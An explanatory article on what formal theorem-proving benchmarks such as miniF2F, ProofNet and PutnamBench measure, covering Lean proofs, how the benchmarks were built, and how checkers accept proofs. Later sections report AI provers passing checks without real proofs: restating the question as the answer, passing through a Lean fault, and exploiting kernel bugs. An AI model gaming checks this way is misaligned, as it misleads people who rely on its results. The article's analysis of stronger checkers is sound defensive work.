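# What formal theorem-proving benchmarks such as miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench measure, and what they leave out

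## Proof assistants, formal libraries and the parts of a benchmark task

miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench are collections of mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Each problem is a theorem in a formal language, a notation so strict that a computer can check every step of a proof. The AI system receives the theorem and writes a proof, and it scores if the computer accepts that proof. The problems come from school olympiads, undergraduate courses and the Putnam, a North American university competition.

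AI developers often quote these scores as evidence of mathematical ability. The scores are appealing because nobody has to read the proofs, and a persuasive but wrong argument gets no credit. But an accepted proof is evidence only of the ability to prove a given statement with given tools. Mathematicians also decide what to prove, state it precisely, search the literature, and notice when an argument needs a theorem from elsewhere. Which of these abilities a pass shows depends on the details of the proof assistant, its library and the benchmark task, so we begin with a small example.

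### A theorem with its proof missing

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checking them mechanically. Most AI research on theorem proving now uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Other proof assistants include Isabelle, HOL Light, Metamath and Rocq (until recently called Coq).

Take a familiar fact: an even number times any whole number is even. In Lean, with the proof still missing, it looks like this.

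```lean
theorem even_times (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  sorry
```

The first line is the formal statement. It names the theorem `even_times` and gives its assumptions in brackets: `m` and `n` are natural numbers (`ℕ`), and `n` is even (labeled `h`). The claim that `m * n` is even comes after the colon. Then `:= by` opens the proof, which consists of the word `sorry`.

`sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, so that people can work on a long file in any order. It relies on a special axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove any statement, true or false, so Lean's documentation rules it out of finished proofs. A benchmark task looks much like the two lines above, and the system under test, called the prover, has to replace `sorry` with a real proof.

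Here is one, adapted from a tutorial called *Mathematics in Lean*.

```lean
theorem even_times (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

Each of the four new lines is a tactic, a command that transforms the current goal or closes it. At the start the goal is `Even (m * n)`. In Lean's main library, `Even n` means that some number added to itself gives `n`. The first tactic, `obtain`, unpacks the assumption `h` accordingly: it calls that number `k` and attaches the label `hk` to the equation. Lean then displays the state of the proof:

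```
m n k : ℕ
hk : n = k + k
⊢ Even (m * n)
```

The upper lines list what the proof can use so far, and the goal follows the symbol `⊢`. To show that `m * n` is even, the proof must provide a number that gives `m * n` when added to itself. The tactic `use m * k` supplies `m * k` as this number, and the goal becomes `m * n = m * k + m * k`. Then `rw [hk]` rewrites `n` as `k + k`, which leaves `m * (k + k) = m * k + m * k`. The tactic `ring`, which proves identities between sums and products, closes this goal and completes the proof, since no other goals remain.

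All of these lines are bookkeeping except the one that introduces the number `m * k`. That number appears nowhere in the statement, so a person or program had to think of it.

Tactics are programs, some of them long, and they can have bugs. Lean therefore doesn't rely on tactics alone to establish that a proof is correct. Running them produces a proof term, an explicit expression in Lean's underlying logic that represents the whole proof, and a small separate component called the kernel checks that term. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this keeps the system's soundness from depending on the code around the kernel. A bug in the `ring` tactic might make a good proof fail, but it should not cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

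The kernel has to be small for this to work, since people must trust it without a further check. HOL Light's core is about 400 lines of code (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019, *HOList*). Lean has several kernels, written by different programmers in different programming languages. If one kernel accepts a proof that another rejects, the difference exposes a bug that using either alone would have missed (Lean developers, 2026).

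The kernel checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether the result is interesting. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, gives the example of 17 plus 18 equals 35, which Lean will certify even though the result is of no interest. The kernel also cannot detect that a formal statement differs from the problem its author had in mind. Lean's reference manual treats the validity of a proof and the meaning of a statement as separate questions, and only the first can be checked mechanically.

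### What a proof may cite

Even the small theorem above relies on Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics for Lean, for the definition of `Even` and the tactic `ring`. According to Lean's developers, Mathlib had more than 750 contributors and over 270,000 theorems by June 2026.

A definition or an earlier theorem that a proof cites is a premise. The smallest possible case appears in the Lean community's *Elementary Number Theory*, a tutorial chapter, where the whole proof that 2 is prime is the name of a library theorem, `Nat.prime_two`. Premises also do subtler work. Suppose a and b are real numbers with a² + b² = 2, and the goal is to show that ab ≤ 1. Lean has a tactic called `nlinarith` for inequalities of this kind, but on its own it fails here. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, describe a proof by an early AI prover that succeeds in one line:

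```lean
nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

`sq_nonneg` is the library's theorem that a square is never negative. Its third use gives the inequality the proof needs, (a − b)² ≥ 0, so 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2, and halving gives the claim. The tactic can do the arithmetic once it has this inequality, but the prover had to supply it by applying the theorem to a − b.

A formal proof may use anything the library already contains. If it needs another result, however famous, the prover must first prove that result in the formal language. In an ordinary mathematical paper, the author can cite a theorem without proving it.

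Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much longer a formal proof can be than a published one. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, and it could cite decades of published work. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude prove the theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude finished in 11 days, working largely on its own. According to a technical report from Anthropic, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line goal, and the model could build on Mathlib and two smaller projects. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them, in 13 million lines of code. Many of those lines may be long-winded, but a good part of the length comes from proving results that a paper could have cited.

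The same rule makes a library more valuable as it grows. At a workshop in New York in June 2025, participants completed a Lean proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The theorem is old, but according to the Simons Foundation, the useful part is the lemmas, which later users can cite without proving them again.

The difficulty of a theorem depends partly on which earlier results are available to the prover. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by posing nearly a hundred classical theorems, all of which people had already proved in Lean, in two forms. One form gave the bare statement. The other added, as explicit assumptions, the earlier results that the known proof relies on. With 64 attempts at each theorem, an openly available prover called DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 5.3% of the bare statements and 26.3%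 of the same theorems with the supporting results supplied. A weaker system, Goedel-Prover-SFT, proved 3.5% in either form, so the supporting results helped only a prover that could use them.

### Testing on a library's own theorems

Before miniF2F appeared in 2021, researchers usually tested a system on theorems from a proof assistant's library. They withheld the proofs of some theorems during training and counted how many the system could prove. Bansal and colleagues did this for HOL Light. *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (Yang and Deng, 2019) used the same method for Coq, *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) for Metamath, and *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) for Lean.

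In the HOL Light, Metamath and Lean tests, a proof could use only theorems that came before the target in the library. Later theorems often depend on the target, so a proof that cited them could be circular.

| Test | Proof assistant | Theorems held out | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Deng | Coq | 13,137, all from projects absent from training | 12.2%; 30.0% with the help of outside automatic provers |
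| Polu and Sutskever | Metamath | about 1,000, chosen at random | 56.2% |
| Han and colleagues | Lean | 3,071, chosen by a scrambling of their names | 48% |

The results in the last column do not form a ranking, because the tests differed. Yang and Deng kept whole projects out of training, so their system was tested on unfamiliar subjects. The other two groups held out individual theorems, so closely related theorems could be in the training data. The libraries also differ in subject matter and in how finely their authors divided proofs into lemmas. Even results for a single library could be based on different sets of theorems. *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (2020) used a version of the Metamath library with 27,218 theorems and tested on 2,720 of them, whereas Polu and Sutskever worked from about 38,000.

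Zheng and colleagues also complained that a formal library resembles a software repository more than a textbook. Many of its lemmas exist only because of some technical choice in that library and have no counterpart in ordinary mathematics or in another proof assistant. A system may deserve credit for proving them, but it is hard to say what the proofs show about its ability.

miniF2F replaced such lemmas with contest and course problems, and its makers wrote the same problems in more than one formal language. That allowed a comparison that the older tests could not provide. Zheng and colleagues applied one method, a language model trained to suggest proof steps, to both Lean and Metamath, with the same computing budget at test time. With one attempt per problem it solved 24.6% of the test problems in Lean and 1.3% in Metamath.

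The mathematics was the same, so most of that gap must come from the formal systems and the training material they offered. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the difference in available tactics was responsible. Metamath has no equivalent of `nlinarith` or `ring`, so a proof there spells out every small substitution, which can take hundreds of steps for an easy exercise. The Metamath version of the prover failed to prove the inequality about ab, which takes one line in Lean. Shared problems made results easier to compare, but scores still depended on both the prover and its tools.

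### From problem to score

A task in a modern benchmark has six parts. The table lists what goes into each and what comes out.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Informal problem | A contest paper, textbook or course | A question in ordinary language |
| Formal statement | The informal problem and the library's definitions | A theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof |
| Library version | One exact release of Mathlib or another library | The definitions and theorems that the task may use |
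| Prover | The formal statement, the library and sometimes the informal text | A candidate proof |
| Checker | The statement, the candidate proof and the same library version | Acceptance or rejection, usually with error messages |
| Score | The verdicts on all tasks | The share of problems solved |

A benchmark has to fix one version of its library because libraries change. In the Lean 3 edition of *Mathematics in Lean*, the assumption that n is even unpacks to n = 2 * k. In today's Mathlib it unpacks to n = k + k, and a proof that relies on the older form can fail. Fixing the version also determines which library results a proof may cite.

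The checker consists of the proof assistant, including its kernel, and some rules against cheating, such as a ban on `sorry`. Researchers usually allow several attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any attempt passes. This score is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

One miniF2F task comes from Problem 11 of the 2000 AMC 12, an American school contest. The problem gives two non-zero real numbers a and b with ab = a − b, and asks contestants to pick a possible value of a/b + b/a − ab from five options. The Lean version states the two assumptions and asserts that the value is 2, so the prover is given the answer and only has to do the algebra. In the sample proof that Zheng and colleagues print, one tactic clears the fractions, another substitutes for ab, and `ring` completes the proof. The library already contains every theorem this needs. A prover that passes has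 shown that it can carry out the calculation in Lean, but whoever wrote the formal statement read the question and settled on 2.

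## How miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench were built

miniF2F has 488 statements, and for each one somebody had to read a problem and decide which theorem to write down. The makers of ProofNet and PutnamBench later did the same with more advanced mathematics. The three teams had different aims, and they handled the parts of a question that don't fit into a theorem in different ways.

### miniF2F

Zheng and colleagues wanted to make comparisons across proof assistants, so they needed problems that people could state in all of them. Olympiad-style problems suited this because they rest on well-known theory and few require new definitions. They began with Lean and Metamath, and versions for Isabelle and HOL Light followed.

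miniF2F divides its problems into a validation set and a test set of 244 each, with the same makeup. Researchers can use the validation set while they develop a prover and keep the test set for the final score.

| Source | Problems in each half |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 20 |
| AIME, an American contest for high scorers on the AMC | 15 |
| AMC | 45 |
| MATH collection, algebra | 70 |
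| MATH collection, number theory | 60 |
| Other school and undergraduate material | 34 |

MATH is a collection of 12,500 school competition problems, written in ordinary language and graded from level 1 to level 5. Zheng and colleagues drew on every level so that miniF2F would have easy problems as well as hard ones. A prover can therefore fail all 20 IMO problems in the test half and still score 92% on it, although people often describe miniF2F as an olympiad benchmark.

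Some of the other problems are very easy. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, print this one as an example:

```lean
theorem mathd_numbertheory_85 :
  1 * 3^3 + 2 * 3^2 + 2*3 + 2 = 53 := by
  sorry
```

The original exercise is to convert 1222 from base 3 to base 10. The formal statement already writes out the conversion and gives the result, so the prover only has to check the arithmetic, which a single Lean tactic can do.

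People wrote all the formal statements by hand. Zheng and colleagues estimated that writing a statement takes a trained person about 15 minutes, and reviewing it takes half as long. Some kinds of question needed a workaround. For a multiple-choice question, like the AMC problem about a and b, they stated only that the right option is correct. They turned word problems into equations, and discarded those where this step was most of the difficulty. When a question said "find all numbers such that", they included the answer in the theorem, so the prover had to show only that it was right and, where necessary, that there were no others. They acknowledged that this can be much easier than the original problem, and that a fair number of IMO problems are of this kind.

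The first Lean version of miniF2F used Lean 3, whose files do not run in Lean 4. A Lean 4 fork of the repository adds a plain-language description of each problem and removes the statements known to be false. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) then found, in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, that the formal and informal versions differed for more than half of the problems, and more repairs followed.

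### ProofNet

A hard contest problem may take great ingenuity, but its solution usually depends on a few elementary facts, whereas research mathematics can require far more background. *ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of perfectoid spaces, objects from modern arithmetic geometry whose definition in Lean depends on more than 3,000 other theorems and definitions. The ProofNet benchmark was meant as a step towards research mathematics, testing whether AI systems can reason with core undergraduate mathematics.

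Its 371 items come mostly from the exercises in well-known textbooks:

- **Analysis:** Rudin, Pugh, and Stein and Shakarchi
- **Linear algebra:** Axler
- **Abstract algebra:** Dummit and Foote, Herstein, and Artin
- **Topology:** Munkres

The set also includes some Putnam problems. Annotators who knew Lean wrote the formal statements. They adapted most of the informal proofs from online solution manuals and wrote a few themselves.

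Each ProofNet item consists of a statement and a proof in ordinary language, and a formal statement in Lean 3. The sample item in the paper is an exercise about groups, which are sets with an operation that behaves somewhat like multiplication. The student must prove that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The formal statement is that every finite group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some natural number p.

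For a prime p, the size of a Sylow p-subgroup is the largest power of p that divides the size of the group. "Normal" is a symmetry condition that some subgroups satisfy, and the one-element subgroup always does. The textbook exercise takes some thought because p must divide 312, which is 8 × 3 × 13, so p can only be 2, 3 or 13. The formal version leaves out this condition, so a prover can choose p = 5, for which the Sylow subgroup has just one element, and there is almost nothing left to prove. The informal proof printed beside it is for a group with 351 elements, not 312.

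ProofNet's main novelty was pairing informal and formal text. A researcher can give a system the formal statement and ask for a proof, as with miniF2F, or give it the English statement and ask for a translation into Lean. A researcher can also give it both statements and the English proof, and ask for a formal version of that proof. Azerbayev and colleagues ran experiments only on translating statements, in both directions. They planned for ProofNet to be used for formal proving too, but the proving scores people now quote come from later work.

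The team used three rules to choose exercises. Each exercise had to be self-contained, depending only on results commonly taught to undergraduates, which excluded multi-part exercises where each part builds on the one before. It also had to be natural to formalise, so the team left out word problems and exercises that required computing an unknown quantity. They also left out Euclidean geometry and combinatorics, because those parts of Mathlib were less mature.

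The ProofNet team's last rule was to avoid theorems that were in Mathlib or likely to enter it, because language models learn from text that includes the library. Mathlib's contributors prefer results in their most general form, so the team looked for exercises that apply a general result to a particular case, such as the one about the group with 312 elements.

These rules make the test cleaner but exclude some of what mathematicians do. Because the problems must be self-contained, a solver never needs a result from beyond the undergraduate curriculum, so the test doesn't measure whether it can recognize when a proof requires one.

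The original ProofNet paper doesn't divide the items into validation and test sets. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025), which reports proving results on ProofNet, lists 185 items for validation and 186 for testing. That paper uses a Lean 4 version of the benchmark. One Lean 4 version, *proofNet-lean4*, was still receiving updates in September 2025.

### PutnamBench

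In 2024, Tsoukalas and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin complained that automatic solvers could finish many miniF2F problems immediately. They wanted a harder test that also drew on undergraduate mathematics, so they built PutnamBench from the problems of a single contest, the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition.

Thousands of students take the Putnam every year, in two three-hour sessions of six problems each. The median score is typically zero out of 120, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* project page. The problems cover analysis and abstract algebra, which do not appear at the IMO, and one problem may combine definitions from several fields.

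The first release of PutnamBench covered the Putnam competitions from 1962 to 2023. It had 640 theorems, all written in Lean 4 and Isabelle and 412 also in Rocq, for a total of 1,692 formal statements. Two doctoral students and five undergraduates wrote the statements over several months. Writing a statement in one language took about 25 minutes, and a second person then spent about 10 minutes checking it. At that rate, the whole set would have taken roughly a thousand hours.

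Translating between proof assistants also meant representing the same mathematical objects in different ways. Problem B2 from the 2006 Putnam says that any n different real numbers include a non-empty selection whose sum is within 1/(n + 1) of an integer. The Lean version uses a built-in type of finite sets. In Isabelle, the students used an ordinary set and added the assumption that it is finite, and in Rocq they used a list without repetitions. A mathematician would regard the three as the same problem, but a prover needs different library lemmas for each.

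In PutnamBench, the solver receives a formal statement, and the original English wording is also available. The team published no proofs and, in an early README, asked others not to publish any, so that AI systems would not learn them in training. The miniF2F team had instead invited researchers to contribute their proofs.

PutnamBench has grown since its release, but only in Lean; the Isabelle and Rocq collections remain at 640 and 412 problems. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* records an increase from 644 Lean problems to 658. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) used 660, and by then the set included the 2024 competition. The Lean set now has 672 problems, and Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved them all by August 25, 2026. Lean percentages from 2024 and 2026 therefore refer to slightly different sets of problems.

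PutnamBench also has no official split. Tsoukalas (2024) announced the benchmark in a thread titled *PutnamBench* on the Lean community's chat server, where he suggested dividing it by year, with older competitions for development and newer ones for testing. On the project page, the maintainers still invite proposals for a split, and researchers usually report results on the whole Lean set.

| | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
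|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Problems | 488 | 371 | 640 at first; now 672 in Lean |
| Sources | School contests, the MATH collection, course material | Undergraduate textbooks, some Putnam problems | Putnam competitions since 1962 |
| Split | 244 validation, 244 test | None at first; later 185 validation, 186 test | None |
| Proof assistants | Lean, Metamath, Isabelle, HOL Light | Lean | Lean, Isabelle, Rocq |
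| Writers of the formal statements | People with some training in formal systems | Annotators who knew Lean | Two doctoral students and five undergraduates |
| What the solver receives | Formal statement | Informal statement, formal statement or both, depending on the task | Formal statement, with English wording available |
| Stated aim | Comparing provers across proof assistants | Progress in translation and proof at undergraduate level | A hard test over a broad range of undergraduate mathematics |
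| Questions that ask for a value | Answer written into the theorem | Left out | Answer kept separate |

### Questions that ask for an answer

The last row of the table matters most for PutnamBench. Tsoukalas and colleagues estimate that about 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer, such as a number, a set of functions, or a yes or no, along with a proof that it is correct. A question like "what is the smallest value?" can't be stated directly as a theorem, because a theorem has to make a claim.

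Problem B2 from 2023, for example, asks for the smallest number of 1s in the binary form of a positive multiple of 2023. The answer is 3. Powers of 2 leave remainders of only 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, and no one or two of these add up to a multiple of 7. Since 2023 is divisible by 7, its multiples must have at least three 1s. The multiple 2³⁴¹ + 2¹³⁶ + 1 has exactly three. A contestant has to work out both halves of this argument without being told beforehand that the answer is 3.

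If the makers of miniF2F had formalised this problem, their theorem would have ended in `= 3`. In PutnamBench the answer has a line of its own. A simplified version looks like this:

```lean
abbrev answer : ℕ := sorry

theorem putnam_2023_b2 :
    sInf {k : ℕ | ∃ n : ℕ, n > 0 ∧
      (Nat.digits 2 (2023 * n)).sum = k} = answer := by
  sorry
```

`Nat.digits 2 (2023 * n)` lists the binary digits of 2023n. Their sum is the number of 1s, and `sInf` takes the smallest sum that occurs. The file has two blanks, one for the answer and one for the proof, so it can be used for two tests. In the harder test, the system has to find the answer and prove it. In the easier one, it is given the correct answer and only has to prove it, as in miniF2F.

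The harder test has a loophole. Lean checks that the first blank contains a natural number, but it doesn't care how the number is described. A solver can simply copy the left side of the equation:

```lean
noncomputable abbrev answer : ℕ :=
  sInf {k : ℕ | ∃ n : ℕ, n > 0 ∧
    (Nat.digits 2 (2023 * n)).sum = k}
```

The keyword `noncomputable` means that the definition doesn't need to provide a program that calculates the value. The theorem now equates the smallest count with itself, so it can be proved with one word, `rfl`, which closes a goal whose two sides are the same. The proof is valid and Lean accepts it, but it doesn't show that the number is 3.

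*Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025) includes a proof of this problem in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the minimisation expression as its answer. To prevent this, the paper adds a second checker that allows only certain functions in an answer. For this problem, the allowed functions include arithmetic, roots, factorials and trigonometric functions, but not `sInf`, set notation or "there exists", so the checker rejected the proof that Lean had accepted.

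Lean users had noticed the loophole within an hour of the benchmark's announcement. In the discussion that Tsoukalas started, the mathematician Adam Topaz pointed out that a solver could answer a yes-or-no question by repeating it. He then showed that requiring a true-or-false value would not help, by defining one as the truth of the then unproved Riemann hypothesis and proving in one line that the hypothesis holds exactly when the value is true. Mario Carneiro, another participant, replied that the answer would have to be literally the word for true or the word for false. A proof with either word in the blank would settle the question.

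That works for yes-or-no questions, but it is harder when the answer is a number or a function. Mathematicians would accept 3, and probably the square root of 2 or a factorial. They would reject a restatement of the problem, but many expressions fall between these cases. Tsoukalas said his team had not tried to define in general what counts as a closed-form answer.

Newer benchmarks have only partly solved this. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems from Google DeepMind and several universities, avoids the blank for yes-or-no questions by stating the conjecture itself as the theorem. Questions that ask for a value still have a separate answer. A README for *Formal Conjectures* warns that a solver asked which numbers have a property can answer "the set of numbers that have the property". It adds that deciding whether an answer is mathematically meaningful is outside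 the project's scope.

Many researchers avoid the issue by testing only the proof. Tsoukalas confirmed that his team wrote the correct answers into the statements before running their first tests. *VERITAS* (2026) used only the 55 of CombiBench's 100 combinatorics problems that state a theorem, leaving out those with an answer to fill in. When the answer is supplied, a PutnamBench result is closer to a miniF2F result than the benchmark's design suggests, because for more than half of the problems the prover starts with an answer that a contestant would have had to find. In the example above, knowing the number 3 still leaves most of the work, but Tsoukalas and colleagues note that finding the answer can be the greater part of a problem.

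### Which subjects the benchmarks cover

The subjects each benchmark covers depend on the formal libraries as well as on the contests and textbooks its problems come from. Tsoukalas and colleagues labeled the 640 original PutnamBench problems by subject. Some problems have more than one label, so the labels total 776.

| Subject | PutnamBench problems | Share of the 640 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 253 | 40% |
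| Analysis | 226 | 35% |
| Number theory | 107 | 17% |
| Geometry | 68 | 11% |
| Linear algebra | 51 | 8% |
| Abstract algebra | 28 | 4% |
| Combinatorics | 26 | 4% |
| Probability | 9 | 1% |
| Set theory | 8 | 1% |

miniF2F is narrower, with a heavy emphasis on school algebra, number theory and inequalities. Zheng and colleagues explained that geometry and combinatorics were hard to state because work on them had barely begun in most proof assistants. The IMO itself regularly sets problems in both subjects, but according to *CombiBench* (2025), miniF2F's IMO problems are all algebra or number theory. ProofNet adds topology and complex analysis, along with much more abstract algebra, and leaves out Euclidean geometry and combinatorics by rule.

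PutnamBench has 68 problems labelled as geometry, but the formal version of such a problem can leave the geometry out. Problem B1 from 1986 describes a rectangle of base b and height h inscribed in a circle of radius 1, and an isosceles triangle in the region that one base of the rectangle cuts off. It asks for the value of h at which the rectangle and the triangle have the same area. The Isabelle version replaces the shapes with two equations, b² + h² = 2² and bh = 0.5b(1 − h/2), and asks for a proof that h = 2/5. Dividing the second equation by b is enough to find h. A contestant has to derive that equation from the figure, which is the geometrical part of the problem, but the person who wrote the formal statement had already done this for the prover.

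Sometimes the library lacks basic facts. Eric Wieser, a Lean user who joined the launch discussion, found that one PutnamBench problem depended on the area of a triangle, for which Mathlib had no formula. The team had stated the problem by describing the triangle as the smallest convex region containing three points and using Mathlib's general notion of volume. To use the rule of half the base times the height, a prover would first have to prove it from the general definition. The same problem may be easier to state in Rocq, which has a large geometry library called GeoCoq.

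Combinatorics has a different difficulty, because many of its problems introduce their own objects, such as a game with particular rules, and somebody has to define these formally before stating the theorem. *CombiBench* found that PutnamBench's 26 combinatorics problems covered a limited range of topics and tried to fill this gap, but *Seed-Prover 1.5* reported significant problems with CombiBench's formal statements. Probability problems can be formalised, but Tsoukalas and colleagues found that a simple-looking question often needs heavy theory.

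The original PutnamBench formalized 640 problems from the Putnam competitions of 1962 to 2023. At twelve problems a year, those competitions had about 740, so roughly a hundred were left out. In March 2025 Joseph Myers, who has worked on formal statements of IMO problems, asked whether there was a list of definitions whose absence from Mathlib had kept problems out of the benchmark. Tsoukalas said there was not, but thought it would be a good idea.

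He also warned that some of the included problems might be hard for the wrong reason. His team had not written proofs, so they could not be sure that their formal statements were the most natural ones, or that Mathlib had the results needed to prove them easily. A prover's failure on such a problem may be due more to gaps in Mathlib than to the prover's own limits.

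## How a submitted proof is accepted and scored

After a prover fills in the blank in a formal statement, a program decides whether the proof counts. Early on, researchers copied the Lean code out of a language model's answer and ran Lean on it, as Thomas Zhu recalls in Xue's *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos* (2026), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server. If Lean reported no errors, the problem counted as solved, whereas a careful checker now does much more.

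### From file to verdict

Problem B1 from the 1988 Putnam is one of the easiest in the competition's history. It asks for a proof that, for any whole numbers a and b that are both at least 2, some positive integers x, y and z satisfy ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. On the PutnamBench project page, Tsoukalas and colleagues show a Lean proof by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It chooses x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, and automatic tactics do the remaining arithmetic. Suppose a prover submits this proof today.

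First the checker compiles the file. Lean runs the tactics and passes the resulting proof term to the kernel. A misspelled lemma or an unfinished goal produces an error, and the submission fails. The word `sorry` produces only a warning, so the checker has to treat that warning as a failure too.

The checker next compares the theorem statement with the original, because the submitted file usually contains its own copy, which might differ. If the copy left out the condition that z is positive, the problem would have the trivial solution x = ab − 1, y = 1 and z = 0. A file can also redefine a symbol so that the same text means something else, so the checker has to compare every definition that the statement uses as well as the text.

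Then the checker looks at the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. A theorem can compile cleanly and still rely on an unfinished one, because Lean attaches the `sorry` warning to the theorem that contains the word, not to later theorems that cite it. Listing the axioms behind a theorem, including those it inherits from other theorems, exposes the gap. For a typical proof that uses Mathlib, the list looks like this:

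```
'putnam_1988_b1' depends on axioms:
  [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These three are standard axioms of Lean's logic. If `sorryAx` also appears, part of the proof is missing. Any other name is an added assumption, which could be the statement the problem asks to prove.

The tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code, and it adds an extra axiom so that the kernel accepts the result without checking it. This is fast, but a bug anywhere in Lean's compiler could let a false theorem through. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report that known bugs of this kind have produced proofs of false statements. They recommend that benchmarks ban the tactic or restrict it carefully.

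Some benchmarks' own files contain axioms. If a benchmark declares a problem's conclusion as an axiom, a prover can "solve" the problem by citing it. Rute (2025) pointed out that some CombiBench problems use axioms. An automatic check for unsound axioms by Ammanamanchi and colleagues raised 199 flags on ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems.

After the axiom check, a separate tool reads the definitions and proofs that Lean stored during compilation and runs them through the kernel again. This catches theorems that a tactic wrongly added to Lean's internal records without a kernel check. If nothing has failed, the checker records a pass.

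A pass shows that the formal statement, as defined in one particular version of the library, follows from the permitted axioms, assuming that Lean's logic is sound, the proof doesn't exploit a kernel bug, and nobody has tampered with the checking. A pass doesn't show that the statement is a fair version of the Putnam problem. The library version matters because the same statement could mean different things in different releases. Lean Eval, a benchmark that Lean's developers maintain, accepts proofs under two versions of Lean, each with its own release of Mathlib. Automatic tests confirm that the problem statements compile under both, but not that they mean the same thing.

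### Why compiling was not enough

Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a fault in the code around the kernel. In unusual circumstances, Lean could drop a theorem before the kernel had checked it, without reporting an error or giving the usual warning about `sorry`. Anyone who judged the proof by whether the file compiled would have accepted it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an openly available AI prover, had passed in this way. One was for a miniF2F problem. The smaller version of the model produced the other two, for PutnamBench. Lean's developers have since fixed the fault.

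Reinforcement learning might make such cases more common, because it rewards a prover whenever the checker accepts its proof, even if the checker is wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues claim that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The three proofs are consistent with that claim, but they don't show whether training led the model to the fault or the model found it by chance.

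Lean's developers now recommend different checks for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit a bug. They treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever the intentions of the people running the prover. For the most serious cases, they recommend a tool called comparator.

The organisation that develops Lean built comparator for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of competitions for AI systems. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool uses two files. The challenge file, which the benchmark's makers control, contains the theorem without a proof. The solution file contains the same theorem with the prover's proof.

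A Lean file can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, and one of them could alter the challenge, so Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, which limits its access to the rest of the computer. Comparator then exports the compiled theorem and its proof to a plain data format. Outside the sandbox, it compares the theorem and its definitions with the challenge, checks the axioms against a permitted list, and replays the proof in the kernel.

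Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest that comparator would not have dealt with the fault behind the three DeepSeek proofs. That seems too pessimistic. Comparator looks for the named theorem in the exported data and sends it to the kernel. Lean had dropped the theorem in those cases, so comparator should not have found it.

Comparator can't detect when a prover fills in an answer blank by merely restating the question, so the developers advise having a person or another program check every filled-in answer.

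### A second kernel

All of these checks rely on the kernel, so a bug in it can let an invalid proof pass. Comparator can therefore also run a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust. Lean Eval requires both kernels to accept every proof.

Researchers found several kernel bugs in 2026, often with the help of AI:

- **July 22:** Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), it could make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator keeps the two apart, so it was safe.
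- **July 28:** The next bug, which Ramana Kumar discovered, worked even against comparator. Nanoda didn't have it. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Kumar could write a proof that exploited this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time.
- **September 14:** Lean's developers fixed three more bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted the false proof based on one of them, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

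The July 28 case involved a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to the developers' account, *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a week-old version of nanoda, a second kernel, had accepted the disproof too. Checking a proof with two kernels is safer than using one, but an attacker who knows a bug in each can get past both.

It's also hard to say how independent two kernels are. A third kernel, lean4lean, derives directly from the official kernel's code and probably shares some of its bugs, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. But the developers believe lean4lean didn't have the September bug that affected both the official kernel and nanoda.

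These bugs probably did not inflate older benchmark scores. The July 28 and September bugs could be triggered only by deliberately constructed input, not by ordinary Lean code. Such bugs matter more for future tests, because AI systems can now find and exploit them. An OpenAI agent later produced two different exploits from one of the September reports.

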